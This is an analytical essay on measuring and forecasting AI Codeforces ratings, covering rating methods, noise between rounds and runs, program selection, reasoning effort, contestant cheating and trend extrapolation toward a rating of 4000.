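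*LiveCodeBench Pro* estimates that assuming instant solutions adds 200 to 300 points to a model's rating. Its method ignores speed, so its ratings may be too low for predicting a model's place in a real contest. The moderate wording of the 4000 question concerns the model's place in each round, so it makes sense to use real submission times there.

The number of attempts can matter even more. In the same tests, o4-mini on its medium setting got 1793 with one attempt per problem and 2334 with ten. OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and a terminal to run its programs. *LiveCodeBench Pro* suggests that the terminal explains most of the remaining 385-point gap. This is plausible, because a model with a terminal can compare its program with a slow but simple one on small inputs, but the paper does not test this explanation.

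OpenAI allowed o3 ten submissions per problem and used a learned scoring function to choose them from 1,162 candidate programs. For one problem of difficulty 2300, only six candidates were correct. Ten chosen at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the scoring function ranked a correct one first. The 2724 rating therefore applies to the whole selection process, and someone who asks o3 for a single program should expect worse results.

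The programming language affects the rating. Quan and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested used Python more than 95% of the time when not given a language, but every model in their comparison got a higher rating when told to use C++, which runs faster.

### Variation between rounds and runs

To see how much such choices matter, Zheng and colleagues collected 37 Codeforces contests from February to September 2025, which had 260 problems in total. They could not get the official tests, so they used 13,691 of their own, most written by language models. They used CodeElo's formula to rate five models, including DeepSeek v3.1, Kimi K2 and o4-mini. Each of their three experiments used eight of the contests, two from each division.

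The first experiment tested the effect of submission order. If a model writes several programs and one is correct, its penalty depends on how many wrong ones it submits first. Zheng and colleagues compared submitting the correct program first with submitting it after all the failures. The largest difference for any model in a single contest was 394 points. The average difference was much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, it was 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine.

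The choice of division made a larger difference. DeepSeek v3.1 got 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, a gap of 1,122 points. But with only two contests per division, much of that gap could be chance. MiniMax-M2's two ratings in Division 1 had a standard deviation of 1,352, so they were about 1,900 points apart.

Larger tests also found sizeable gaps. In Quan and colleagues' results, OpenAI's o1-mini got 1906 in Division 3 and 1197 in combined rounds. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 1834 in Division 3 and 1402 in Division 1. Both models got higher ratings in the easier contests, but Kimi K2 did the opposite in Zheng and colleagues' test, with 2389 in Division 1 and 1501 in Division 4. Subtracting a fixed number therefore can't convert a Division 3 rating into a Division 1 rating.

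In the third experiment, each model attempted the same eight contests three times. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1832 in the first run, 1503 in the second and 1483 in the third, a range of 349 points. Kimi K2's average varied by only 29 points. The largest difference between runs of a single contest was 1348 points, when DeepSeek v3.1 solved one Division 1 problem in one run and none in another.

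These headline figures are the largest differences that Zheng and colleagues found, so they show how misleading a careless comparison can be, not how large the error typically is. The tests the researchers used may also have accepted some wrong programs, which would inflate the ratings. But the experiments show that a gap of 500 points, such as the one between DeepSeek's two figures for R1, can arise without any change in the model.

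Averaging over many rounds reduces the error. Quan and colleagues found that most models' ratings had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points between contests. If the contests are independent, the standard error of the average is this standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of contests, or about 50 points for their 54 contests. For the ten rounds in the model question it would be 95 to 160 points, so a reported rating of 4000 could easily come from a system with a true rating of 3850 or 4150.

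Quan and colleagues argue that an official rating is much noisier than their average. They assume that after each round the site moves a rating halfway to the contestant's latest performance, and conclude that the rating's variance never falls below that of a single contest. But under their assumption, the long-run variance *x* satisfies $x = (x + V)/4$, where *V* is the variance of one contest, so $x = V/3$. An official rating would then be about as precise as an average of three contests. The site's real rule moves ratings by less than half the distance, which makes them even steadier but slower to reflect a contestant's improvement.

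Repeating runs on the same rounds reduces only the error from variation between runs. If the rounds happen to suit a model, its measured rating will be too high in every run. A tester with a limited budget should therefore usually add new rounds before repeating old ones.

### Ratings near the top of the scale

All these methods have trouble rating a system that is much better than its opponents. When the rating is estimated from a single round, no finite rating fits the winner's place. OpenAI's method gives no finite estimate when a model wins every round, because a higher rating always makes the results more likely. The same is true of a model that solves every problem, unless a prior limits its rating.

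CodeElo's formula gives a winning model a finite rating only because it treats first place as if one human were expected to finish ahead of the model. The winner's rating therefore depends on the number of rivals. A model that beats ten rivals rated 3500 gets about 3880, and one that beats twenty gets about 4010, even if the two models are equally strong.

An AI that beat the ten highest-rated humans on Codeforces in May 2026, in a contest with no other entrants, would get a rating of about 3950. If a hundred contestants rated 3000 had also entered and lost, its rating would be about 4020, so whether it reached 4000 would depend on how many weaker contestants entered.

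With *m* − 1 in the formula, the winner has no finite rating, so the computed value depends on the upper limit of the search. Li and colleagues' *Solvita* paper gives a range from −500 to 5000 as an example. With those limits, a system that performed at 2900 in eleven rounds and won the twelfth would be rated about 5000 for the twelfth. Its average would be 3075, enough for the title of Legendary Grandmaster.

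When a system wins every round, it is better to report a lower bound on its rating. A contestant rated 4000 has a 77% chance of beating "Benq", the highest-rated human in May 2026, in any one round, and about a 7% chance of doing so ten times in a row. If an AI won all ten rounds, its rating would probably be above 4000. A standard 95% lower bound would be about 3975.

If the strongest opponent in those ten rounds had been rated 3400, the same calculation would give only about 3580, although results against the rest of the field would raise the estimate somewhat. The model question counts a system that wins all ten rounds as rated above 4000, which is reasonable if the best humans compete but generous if they don't.

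Fitting a rating to solved problems does not avoid this limitation, because no problems are hard enough. The hardest problems in Quan and colleagues' collection and in OpenAI's test are rated 3500. The table shows how a test of 50 problems with that rating would work for contestants of different strengths.

| True rating | Expected share solved | Standard error with 50 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 3500 | 50% | 49 |
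| 3800 | 85% | 69 |
| 4000 | 95% | 109 |
| 4200 | 98% | 188 |

On average, a contestant rated 3800 would solve 42 of the 50 problems, and one rated 4000 would solve 47. A tester who assigned the higher rating to contestants who solved at least 46 and the lower rating to the rest would be wrong about one time in eight. With ten problems, the expected difference is one problem.

Fifty such problems are hard to find. OpenAI's 12 rounds, which took place over about eight months, contained ten. At that rate, collecting 50 would take more than three years, and all of them would have to be newer than the model's training data. Their difficulty is also uncertain, because a problem that no human solves during a round has no finite best-fitting difficulty.

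A prior lets us calculate a rating even for a model that solves all 50 problems, but the prior then largely determines the result. If the prior is centred on 3000, the rating would be about 4210 with a standard deviation of 500 and about 4420 with a standard deviation of 1000. That difference comes only from the choice of prior, so it isn't evidence of progress.

### Contestants who use AI

Both methods rely on human contestants' results to set the scale. If some contestants secretly use AI, their results change other contestants' ratings and the measured difficulty of problems.

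Contestants who use AI affect a model's rating most directly by lowering its place. Suppose a model would finish tenth in a round, but 18 people with low ratings use AI and finish ahead of it. The number of humans ahead rises from 9 to 27, and the formula treats the extra 18 as weak contestants who happened to beat the model. The model's rating for the round falls by roughly 190 points or more. The distortion shrinks once those accounts' ratings rise to match their AI-assisted results.

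By then, much of their gain has come from honest contestants, whose ratings fall even though they are as good as before. A model that performs as well as one of these contestants gets a lower rating than it would have earlier. Problems can also seem easier than they are. Um_nik, one of the ten highest-rated contestants in May 2026, has suggested that when a problem gets many solutions, it may now be because the problem is easy for a language model, not for a human. If the site lowers the problem's difficulty rating as a result, a model gets less credit for solving it.

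These effects all make models look weaker. At least one other effect makes them look stronger, because someone who reached 2500 with AI and then competes without it is an easy opponent with a high rating. It would be surprising if this outweighed the rest, but nobody seems to have measured the net effect.

Much of the evidence for widespread AI use is complaints. In March 2025, soullless wrote in *Mass cheating using AI* that the number of cheaters in one round had increased tenfold "if not a hundredfold", based on a screenshot of the standings. SirOcylder complained that Global Round 29 had included a mathematical problem that suited language models, and that many accounts with otherwise poor results had solved it. The site later rolled back the ratings.

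DNR reported in a post that AI had solved at least seven problems in a Division 1 round, enough for a fast cheater to finish in the top four, and that AI users had beaten "tourist" in two Division 1 rounds in a row. One commenter guessed that more than a fifth of the top 100 in such rounds were cheaters, even after the site had removed some. DNR concluded that ratings "don't have much value any more". The post is good evidence that AI can now affect the top of the standings, but DNR identified the cheaters by looking at their accounts, and the commenter's estimate is only an impression.

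Pan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *FAIR*, downloaded the records of 336 rated Codeforces contests from 2022 to 2025, with 4.8 million participations, and compared the periods before and after the site announced its AI rule in September 2024. The share of contestants the site punished stayed stable, but signs of automation became more common.

The study's indicators included the share of accepted programs written in Python and unusually regular timing, where a contestant solved at least three problems at almost equal intervals. Neither proves that anyone used AI, since a person can prefer Python or work at a steady pace. The stable punishment rate doesn't prove honesty either, because it counts only people the site caught. The study supports the view that contestants' behaviour has changed, but it does not establish how many of them use AI.

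Pan and colleagues also surveyed 207 contestants, who strongly agreed that using AI during a contest is cheating (4.56 on a scale from 1 to 5). Cheaters have little reason to answer such a survey or to admit cheating if they do, so the survey is weak evidence about how common cheating is.

The highest rating on the site fell from 4009 in November 2024, when Quan and colleagues collected their data, to 3792 in May 2026. This drop is consistent with some deflation but doesn't establish it, because each figure is one person's rating and a few bad rounds could explain the difference.

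Organisers can also change the rating scale when they try to make contests resistant to AI. Some of the problem setters Pan and colleagues interviewed test easy problems on a language model and replace any that it solves instantly. Others think preventing cheating is the site's job. If more setters choose AI-resistant problems, an unchanged model will do worse in newer rounds.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* found that over several recent contests, o4-mini-high's rating fell from above 2300 to around 1900 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by nearly 600 points. The paper suggests that AI-resistant problems or ordinary changes in contest style could explain the declines. But ratings vary by hundreds of points between rounds, so a few contests are not enough to tell whether either explanation is right.

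Testers have to choose between old rounds, which have cleaner human results but problems the model may have seen during training, and rounds that are new to the model. New rounds seem better, because memorised solutions can inflate a model's rating, while the main effects of cheating lower it. Testers can reduce the effects of cheating by waiting until the site has removed the cheaters it finds. They can also run one old model on every new round. If its rating falls steadily over dozens of rounds, the scale has probably changed, and they can adjust other models' ratings to match.

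### What a reported rating should include

A useful report might read as follows.

> We estimate the system's rating at 3870, with a standard error of 110. We tested version 2 once on each of the 14 Division 1 and combined rounds held from March to August. Its training data ended in February. It could submit up to ten programs per problem, with the usual penalties, and used a terminal but not the internet. We scored it using its real submission times and Codeforces' full tests. We then fitted one rating to its places in all 14 rounds, using the humans' ratings before each round and the standings after the site had removed cheaters. It won two rounds. The appendix lists its place and submissions in every round.

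With this information, another tester could recalculate the rating using a different formula or assumption about speed. The list of places matters most, because it also shows whether a high average comes from consistently good results or from one or two wins. If the system had won all 14 rounds, the report should give a lower bound on its rating and the ratings of the strongest humans in each round.

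Naming the rounds also lets readers check whether they were new to the model. The *Solvita* paper reports ratings above 3000 for a system built on models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, based on 12 rounds, numbered 952 to 963, that it describes as later than the training cutoff. OpenAI's list dates Round 942 to April 2024 and Round 969 to August 2024, so these rounds must have taken place between those dates. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is much older than Opus 4.6, had a training cutoff of October 2024. The newer models had probably seen many of the problems, so a forecaster should give those ratings little weight.

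## The record of AI ratings since 2022

Few ratings come with all of this information. The published ratings still show a clear rise, from the level of an ordinary contestant in 2022 to the level of the ten best humans in 2026. The speed of the rise is less clear, because developers tested their systems in different ways and some of the strongest systems have no published rating.

### The reported ratings

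The record begins in February 2022, when Google's DeepMind estimated the rating of its AlphaCode system at 1238. AlphaCode 2 followed in December 2023. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* places AlphaCode 2 in the 85th percentile on Codeforces but doesn't give its rating. The same paper puts a rating of 1258 at the 62nd percentile and 1673 at the 89th, so AlphaCode 2's rating was probably around 1600.

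In September 2024 OpenAI published ratings for several systems on the same day. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, got 808, well below AlphaCode. Among the systems that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, o1-preview got 1258, o1 got 1673, and o1-ioi, a version with extra training for that year's informatics olympiad, got 1807. OpenAI announced o3 that December, and its detailed paper gives the model a rating of 2724.

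The next much higher rating came more than a year later, in February 2026, when Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported a rating of 3455 for an upgraded version of the company's most intensive reasoning mode. According to Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the test used 222 problems from April to October 2025, with one attempt at each. A Codeforces user, dhuamanilu (2026), noted that Google listed the result as "No tools", which would mean the model could not run its programs before submitting them.

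Google DeepMind included only problems with a difficulty above 1500 on CLIST, a separate site that makes its own difficulty estimates. Leaving out the easier problems may raise the model's rating slightly, since AI systems sometimes fail problems far below their level. If Google also used CLIST's difficulties to calculate the model's rating of 3455, that rating may not be exactly on the Codeforces scale.

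The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026. It reported a rating of 3206 for the larger model, V4-Pro, at its maximum thinking budget. The models' technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), says that this rating would rank 23rd among human contestants. In the same release, DeepSeek listed ratings of 3168 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 3052 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The highest published rating is 3471, for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) dates it to 10 September 2026. The model's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes the test only as an internal benchmark, so outsiders cannot check which rounds it used. On 1 December the model was still first in AnotherWrapper's *Codeforces Leaderboard* (2026), a list of published ratings.

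| Reported | System | Rating | Conditions and test-time compute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2022 | AlphaCode | 1238 | Up to a million candidate programs per problem, ten submissions | DeepMind |
| Dec 2023 | AlphaCode 2 | About 1600, from its percentile | As for AlphaCode | OpenAI |
| Sep 2024 | GPT-4o | 808 | Simulated rounds, no long reasoning | OpenAI |
| Sep 2024 | o1-preview | 1258 | Simulated rounds, long reasoning | OpenAI |
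| Sep 2024 | o1 | 1673 | Simulated rounds, long reasoning | OpenAI |
| Sep 2024 | o1-ioi | 1807 | Simulated rounds, without its selection strategy | OpenAI |
| Dec 2024 | o3 | 2724 | 12 simulated rounds, ten submissions chosen from 1,162 candidates | OpenAI |
| Feb 2025 | o1-ioi | 2214 | Simulated rounds, with its full selection strategy | OpenAI |
| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 3455 | 222 problems, one attempt each, intensive reasoning mode | Google DeepMind |
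| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 3168 | Rating published by DeepSeek, not OpenAI | DeepSeek |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3206 | Maximum thinking budget | DeepSeek |
| Sep 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3471 | Internal benchmark, maximum effort | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |

The table leaves out the *Solvita* ratings above 3000 because the models that earned them had probably seen many of the problems. It also leaves out GrandCode, whose three wins are too few for a reliable rating.

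### Growth per month

Each growth rate below is the difference between two ratings divided by the number of months between the dates when developers announced them.

| From | To | Points gained | Months | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | o1-ioi (1807) | 569 | 31.3 | 18 |
| AlphaCode | o3 | 1,486 | 34.6 | 43 |
| o1-preview | o3 | 1,466 | 3.3 | about 450 |
| o1-ioi (1807) | o3 | 917 | 3.3 | about 280 |
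| o3 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 731 | 13.8 | 53 |
| o3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 747 | 20.7 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 | 6.9 | 2 |
| AlphaCode | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2,233 | 55.3 | 40 |

The frontier record, the highest rating reported for any AI up to a given date, rose by 18 points a month from AlphaCode until September 2024, then by more than 900 points in 14 weeks. The average of 43 points a month from AlphaCode to o3 therefore does not describe a typical month.

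The rate of 450 points a month from o1-preview to o3 overstates how fast OpenAI's best systems improved. OpenAI published o1-preview's rating together with higher ones for o1 and o1-ioi, so o1-preview was never its best system. Starting from o1-ioi's 1807 cuts the rate to about 280. OpenAI had also entered o1-ioi in the olympiad that month with a selection strategy that raises its rating to 2214, and starting from 2214 cuts the rate to about 160. OpenAI did not publish that rating until February 2025, after o3 had passed it, so it was never the frontier record.

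The average monthly gain since o3 depends mostly on the end date chosen. It is 53 points if the period ends with Deep Think and 36 if it ends with V4.1-Flash, because the published record barely rose between February and September 2026.

Measurement error makes rates calculated over short periods even less reliable. If each rating has a standard error of 100 points, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 140. Over the seven months from Deep Think to V4.1-Flash, that works out to 20 points a month, so the true rate could easily have been 20 or 30 points a month instead of 2. Over the 35 months from AlphaCode to o3, it works out to only 4 points a month.

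Ratings rose by about 40 points a month over the whole record, which is a reasonable summary, but that rate need not hold in future. The period from AlphaCode to o1-ioi was also long, and extrapolating its 18 points a month would have predicted a rating near 1860 in December 2024, when o3 reached 2724.

### Sampling and selection

The two AlphaCode systems relied on writing a huge number of programs for each problem. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem with any one program. The chance that at least one program is correct is about 0.1% with ten programs and nearly 100% with a million. The system then has to find a correct program among the million without seeing the site's tests, and it can submit only ten.

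OpenAI's o1-ioi chose which programs to submit by a method resembling AlphaCode's. At the olympiad, it wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. It also wrote generators for random test inputs and programs to check that these inputs followed the problem's rules. The system ran every candidate on 256 such inputs and grouped together the candidates whose outputs all matched. Correct programs usually produce the same outputs, while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways. The system then ranked the groups, using a learned scoring function and penalties for failing the examples in the problem statement, and submitted the best candidate from the top-ranked group.

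OpenAI measured a Codeforces rating of 1807 for the model alone. Discarding every program that failed the examples in the problem statement raised the rating to 2092, and the full strategy raised it to 2214. The simple filter therefore accounted for 285 of the 407 points gained.

The strategy for choosing submissions still missed many good programs that the model had written. At the olympiad, the model scored 213 points using the strategy, compared with an average of 156 for submissions chosen at random. When OpenAI raised the limit from 50 submissions per problem to 10,000, the model scored 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal.

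Selecting among o3's programs contributed a great deal to its rating, although OpenAI presents o3 as a model that no longer needs strategies designed by people. The model learned, for example, to check its fast programs against slow but simple ones. OpenAI's per-problem results cover 102 problems. A single program from o3 would have solved about 46 of them on average, ten chosen at random would have solved about 62, and the ten that the scoring function ranked highest solved 73. The ratings fitted to these results are roughly 2100, 2500 and 2800, respectively.

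The number of attempts also affects the growth rate from o3 to Deep Think, because Google allowed only one attempt per problem. Compared with o3's rating when it submits a single program, Deep Think's rating is about 1,350 points higher, a gain of nearly 100 points a month instead of 53. This probably overstates the gain, because Deep Think may have used far more computation for its one answer than o3 used for one of its programs. Under equal conditions, the rate could be anywhere between those two.

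*OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) got a similar gain from selection with a much newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model writes 20 programs and then judges them in pairs, comparing each with four others. A version of the Elo model turns these judgements into a ranking. The system drops the worst five programs, has the model rewrite the other 15 using its own criticisms, and also keeps the original versions of the best five. After three such rounds, 100 further comparisons determine which program to submit. Each problem takes 20 + 3 × (40 + 15) + 100 = 285 calls to the model and about 27 minutes.

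The method raised the model's estimated rating by 405 points. On 73 Codeforces problems, all newer than the model's training data, the share it solved rose from 80% to 96%. Choosing the best of the first 20 programs alone raised the share to 92%, so most of the gain on these problems came from selection rather than rewriting. The set is small and its problems are rated only up to about 3100, so the result is weak evidence about a system rated near 4000.

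Zhou and colleagues point out that Deep Think leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 411 points on *LiveCodeBench Pro*, almost the same as o1-ioi's gain of 407. The match must be partly luck, since the models, problems and numbers of samples all differed. But a gain of several hundred points from selection seems normal. A developer can get most of that gain only once, so a forecaster should not expect the same jump from every new model.

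### Reinforcement learning

The models themselves also improved, which selection cannot explain. The main cause seems to be reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. A model tries a problem many times, a computer tests each program, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct programs more likely.

OpenAI credits reinforcement learning for the rise from GPT-4o's 808 to o1-preview's 1258, and further training for o1's 1673. Both models also reason for longer than GPT-4o, so the extra computation contributed too. The step from o1 to o1-ioi is easier to interpret because OpenAI continued o1's training with an emphasis on hard programming problems, and the rating rose by 134 points without any selection strategy. OpenAI used much more training compute for o3 than for o1.

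A second example is DeepSeek's V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model. DeepSeek released a new version on 31 July 2026 with the same size and architecture as the April version. Only the post-training had changed, which is the stage after the model learns to predict text and includes reinforcement learning. The April version had a rating of 3052. The V4.1-Flash report lists 3289 for V4-Flash, apparently for the July version, since the other scores match. The new post-training therefore seems to have added 237 points, though part of the gain could come from a change in DeepSeek's internal test.

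To post-train V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek generated far more practice tasks, including many that the model helped to write, and had other AI agents check them for errors. It used no new algorithms. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes essentially all the gains from post-training to the scale and quality of these tasks. But DeepSeek also changed the model's architecture and initial training data, so we can't tell how much of the 182-point lead over the July V4-Flash came from the tasks.

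### Longer reasoning

A model trained in this way can often solve more problems if it reasons for longer. DeepSeek tested its April models at two thinking budgets, "High" and "Max". V4-Pro's rating rose from 2919 on High to 3206 on Max, and V4-Flash's rose from 2816 to 3052. V4-Flash, the smaller model, therefore scored higher on Max than V4-Pro did on High.

DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash to adjust the length of its reasoning to an effort level *b* between 1 and 100. During training, the model loses some of its reward for each token (a word or part of a word) of reasoning, and the size of the penalty is proportional to

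$$k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b - b_{\min})/\tau}$$

where $b_{\min}$ is the lowest level used in training and τ sets how quickly the penalty shrinks. At low effort, a long argument costs the model more than it is likely to gain, so it learns to be brief. At high effort, the penalty is small, and it pays to keep checking.

Raising the effort level brings diminishing returns. On eight other reasoning tests, raising it from 25 to 100 increased the average score from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Levels from 60 to 80 gave most of the improvement with less than half the tokens used at the maximum. Those tests did not include Codeforces, and the April models gained more than 200 points from their last step in thinking budget, so the final increase in effort may matter more on hard contest problems.

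### Ratings at constant cost

The frontier record is the highest rating any AI system has achieved at any cost, while a rating at constant cost is the highest achievable with a fixed budget per problem. The two can grow at very different rates, because a developer can raise the frontier record by spending more on each problem, and cheaper models can improve without setting a record.

From February to September 2026, the frontier record rose by 16 points. From April to September, the rating of DeepSeek's small model rose from 3052 (V4-Flash) to 3471 (V4.1-Flash), or about 90 points a month. The small model's running cost probably stayed fairly similar. V4-Flash used 13 billion of its parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, for each token. V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, according to DeepSeek (2026), and DeepSeek also cut its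 prices. V4-Pro, which had a lower rating than V4.1-Flash, used 49 billion.

This is only a rough comparison at constant cost. Both ratings are for the highest effort setting, where the newer model may write more tokens per problem than the older one. AnotherWrapper plots prices per token against ratings, which also leaves out the number of tokens each model writes. A model that costs half as much per token but writes three times as many tokens is more expensive to use.

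To measure growth at constant cost properly, testers would have to run each model on the same rounds with a fixed budget, such as $1 per problem. No published series does this. The question about 4000 sets no cost limit, so the frontier record is the right one to use for it. Cheap models still matter, because a developer can afford to sample thousands of times from a cheap model rated 3471.

### Second-hand and missing ratings

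Some ratings in the record come from someone other than the system's developer. The 3168 for GPT-5.4 was published by DeepSeek, not OpenAI. DeepSeek's technical report describes V4-Pro as comparable to GPT-5.4 in DeepSeek's own evaluation. V4-Pro's 38-point lead supports that description, since a lead of that size means finishing ahead only 55% of the time and is well within the usual error.

A laboratory that tests a rival's model can use the same problems and rules as for its own, but it may not know the best settings for the rival's model and has some interest in the result. Technical faults can also distort the comparison. Google DeepMind left GPT-5.2 out of its Codeforces results because requests to OpenAI's service kept timing out, and it dropped Claude Opus 4.6 from two olympiad tests because the model returned empty answers. A less careful tester might have counted these faults as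 wrong answers. Ratings from a rival laboratory are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

Missing ratings are a bigger problem. AnotherWrapper tracks 395 models and lists a Codeforces rating for only 18 of them. DeepSeek's comparison table for V4.1-Flash has no rating for Anthropic's Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Moonshot's Kimi K3, although it gives their scores on many other tests. Even DeepSeek reports ratings irregularly. When it updated V4.1-Flash on 17 October, it published eleven other scores, nearly all of them higher than in September, but no Codeforces rating.

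As a result, the published record has probably fallen behind the best systems. A contestant rated 3471 would finish ahead of the top human of May 2026 only about 14% of the time. Yet in July OpenAI's system beat all the finalists at AtCoder, using a model that Borys Minaiev, an OpenAI researcher, called comparable to GPT-5.6. Minaiev also said they could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier, The Decoder reports. If he is right, the best systems improved a great deal in the first half of 2026, while the published record stayed at 3455.

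## Extrapolating the trend to a central date

The simplest way to turn this record into a date is to assume that ratings keep rising at a constant rate. If the latest rating is $R_0$ at time $t_0$, the target is $R^*$ and ratings rise by *g* points a month, the central date is

$$t^* = t_0 + \frac{R^* - R_0}{g}$$

A forecaster in early 2025 who wanted to know when an AI would reach a rating of 4000 could start from o3's rating of 2724, which OpenAI announced in December 2024. The gap is 1,276 points. From AlphaCode to o3, the record rose by roughly 500 points a year, or 42 a month. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 30 months, which gives July 2027. At 133 points a month, a rate one forecaster proposed at the time, it would take under 10 months, which gives October 2025.

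The forecast date depends much more on the rate of improvement than on the exact starting point. If o3's true rating were 100 points lower, the July 2027 date would move by less than two and a half months.

### Why a straight line

Under the Elo formula, a player with a lead of *d* points has odds of winning of 10 to the power *d*/400. An AI that gains 42 points a month therefore raises its odds against any fixed opponent by about 27% every month, whether it is rated 1500 or 3500. Linear growth in rating means exponential growth in the odds of winning, which is a natural first guess for a technology that keeps improving.

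The scale also has no ceiling, and chess programs are rated above the best humans. University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of lecture notes, counts eleven intervals of 200 points from an adult beginner to the world champion, and another four from the champion to chess programs.

Percentage scores behave differently. The table shows how many problems of difficulty 3000 a contestant would solve at different ratings.

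| Rating | Share solved |
|---|---|
| 2200 | 1% |
| 2600 | 9% |
| 3000 | 50% |
| 3400 | 91% |
| 3800 | 99% |

Each step is 400 rating points, but the gains are 8, 41, 41 and 8 percentage points. A straight line through the scores at 2600 and 3000 would pass 100% before 3500. Forecasters of percentage scores therefore fit an S-shaped curve, or first convert each score *s* to its logit, log(*s*/(100 − *s*)), which spreads out the scores near 0 and 100. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests this conversion among others for predicting missing benchmark scores, and moves scores of exactly 0 or 100 slightly inwards because their logits are infinite. Ratings already include this conversion, because for problems of equal difficulty the logit is proportional to the contestant's rating minus that difficulty.

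A change in the rating scale can still break a trend. FIDE, the international chess federation, found that ratings below 2000 predicted results poorly, and in March 2024 it raised them all at once. A rating of 1000 became 1400, and a rating of 1900 became 1940. A trend line fitted across that date would include a jump that did not come from better play.

### Vinding's projection

The rate of 133 points a month comes from Magnus Vinding's *Naive projection about o4 and beyond*. Vinding noticed that GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini and o3-mini were spaced about 400 points apart. People at OpenAI had said that training runs for reasoning models took around three months, so he projected another 400 points every three months for models that cost about as much to run as o1-mini. That gave 2400 for o4 in March 2025, 2800 for o5 in June, 3200 for o6 in September and 3600 for o7 in December. High compute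 seemed to add about 700 points to o3, so he added 700 to his o7 figure, which gave about 4300 by December 2025.

The table compares his projection with the slower line and the published record. For March and June 2026, it adds the same 700 points to his figures for cheaper models.

| Date | Vinding, high compute | 42 points a month from o3 | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 4300 | 3230 | 2724 |
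| March 2026 | 4700 | 3350 | 3455 |
| June 2026 | 5100 | 3480 | 3455 |

The slower line was 500 points too high in December 2025 but within about 100 points in March and June. Published ratings understate the best systems' ability, so Vinding's real error was probably smaller than the error in the table. But Minaiev said OpenAI could not have solved most of the July 2026 AtCoder problems six months earlier, so probably no system deserved a rating of 4300 in December 2025.

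The three-month cycle was slightly too short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates o4-mini to April 2025, GPT-5 to August and GPT-5.2 to December, so OpenAI's main releases came about four months apart. The longer gap accounts for only one missing step, or 400 points, by the end of the year.

The assumption about the gain per model failed badly. o4-mini had a reported rating of 2719 when given several attempts and a terminal. GPT-5.4 came out nearly eleven months later, and DeepSeek measured its rating at 3168, about 450 points higher. Vinding's rate would have given a gain of about 1,400. The two tests differed, and DeepSeek may have underrated a rival's model, but these factors are unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 1,000 points.

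There was little evidence for 400 points per cycle even in early 2025. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on the same day, so the 400-point gap between them does not measure progress over time. The step from GPT-4o to o1-preview included the switch to long reasoning, which could happen only once, and Vinding noted that o1-preview also cost more to run. Only the step from o1-mini to o3-mini showed what one training cycle could add at constant cost.

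Vinding's assumption about cost was somewhat more accurate. From April to September 2026, DeepSeek's small model gained about 90 points a month, two thirds of Vinding's rate, at a roughly similar running cost. But it had reached only 3471 by September, while he had projected 4400 for cheap models by June.

### Regression on compute

A trend over time ignores why ratings rise. Regression on compute uses one of the causes, with a model such as

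$$R = a + k \log_2 C$$

where *C* is the computation used and *k* is the number of rating points gained each time it doubles. The forecaster estimates *k* from past models, predicts how fast *C* will grow, and works out when *R* reaches 4000. There is some support for this approach. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI reports that o1 improved consistently with both more reinforcement learning and more test-time compute, although its plots show scores in competition mathematics.

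Estimating *k* is difficult. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute of large training runs doubles about every nine months. A rise of 42 points a month would then be 378 points per doubling. But over the same period developers also improved their algorithms, added reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer, so much of the gain came from those changes. A forecaster who attributes it all to training compute would wrongly expect ratings to stop rising if compute stopped growing.

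In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) try to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. They estimate the effect of compute by comparing models that share a training recipe, then attribute the remaining progress to algorithms. On their scale of general capability, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Algorithms contributed about 0.3 of those units, with an uncertainty range of 0.1 to 0.5.

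*k* may also shrink as ratings rise. In early experiments with the chess program Belle, Ken Thompson found that searching deeper raised the program's rating less once it was above about 2000.

The necessary data are often unavailable for recent models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the records of 62 AI systems. Of the 27 closed systems, whose developers do not release the model, 19 had no estimate of training compute, including every one released in 2026. Most Codeforces ratings are also published without the test-time compute used. In early 2025, our forecaster would have had to guess the compute of OpenAI's models to fit a regression to them.

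### Prediction through a general index

If a target has few data points, a forecaster can project a broader measure of capability and then convert it into the target. Ho and colleagues build such a measure from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that a model of capability $C_m$ gets a score of

$$\text{score} = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

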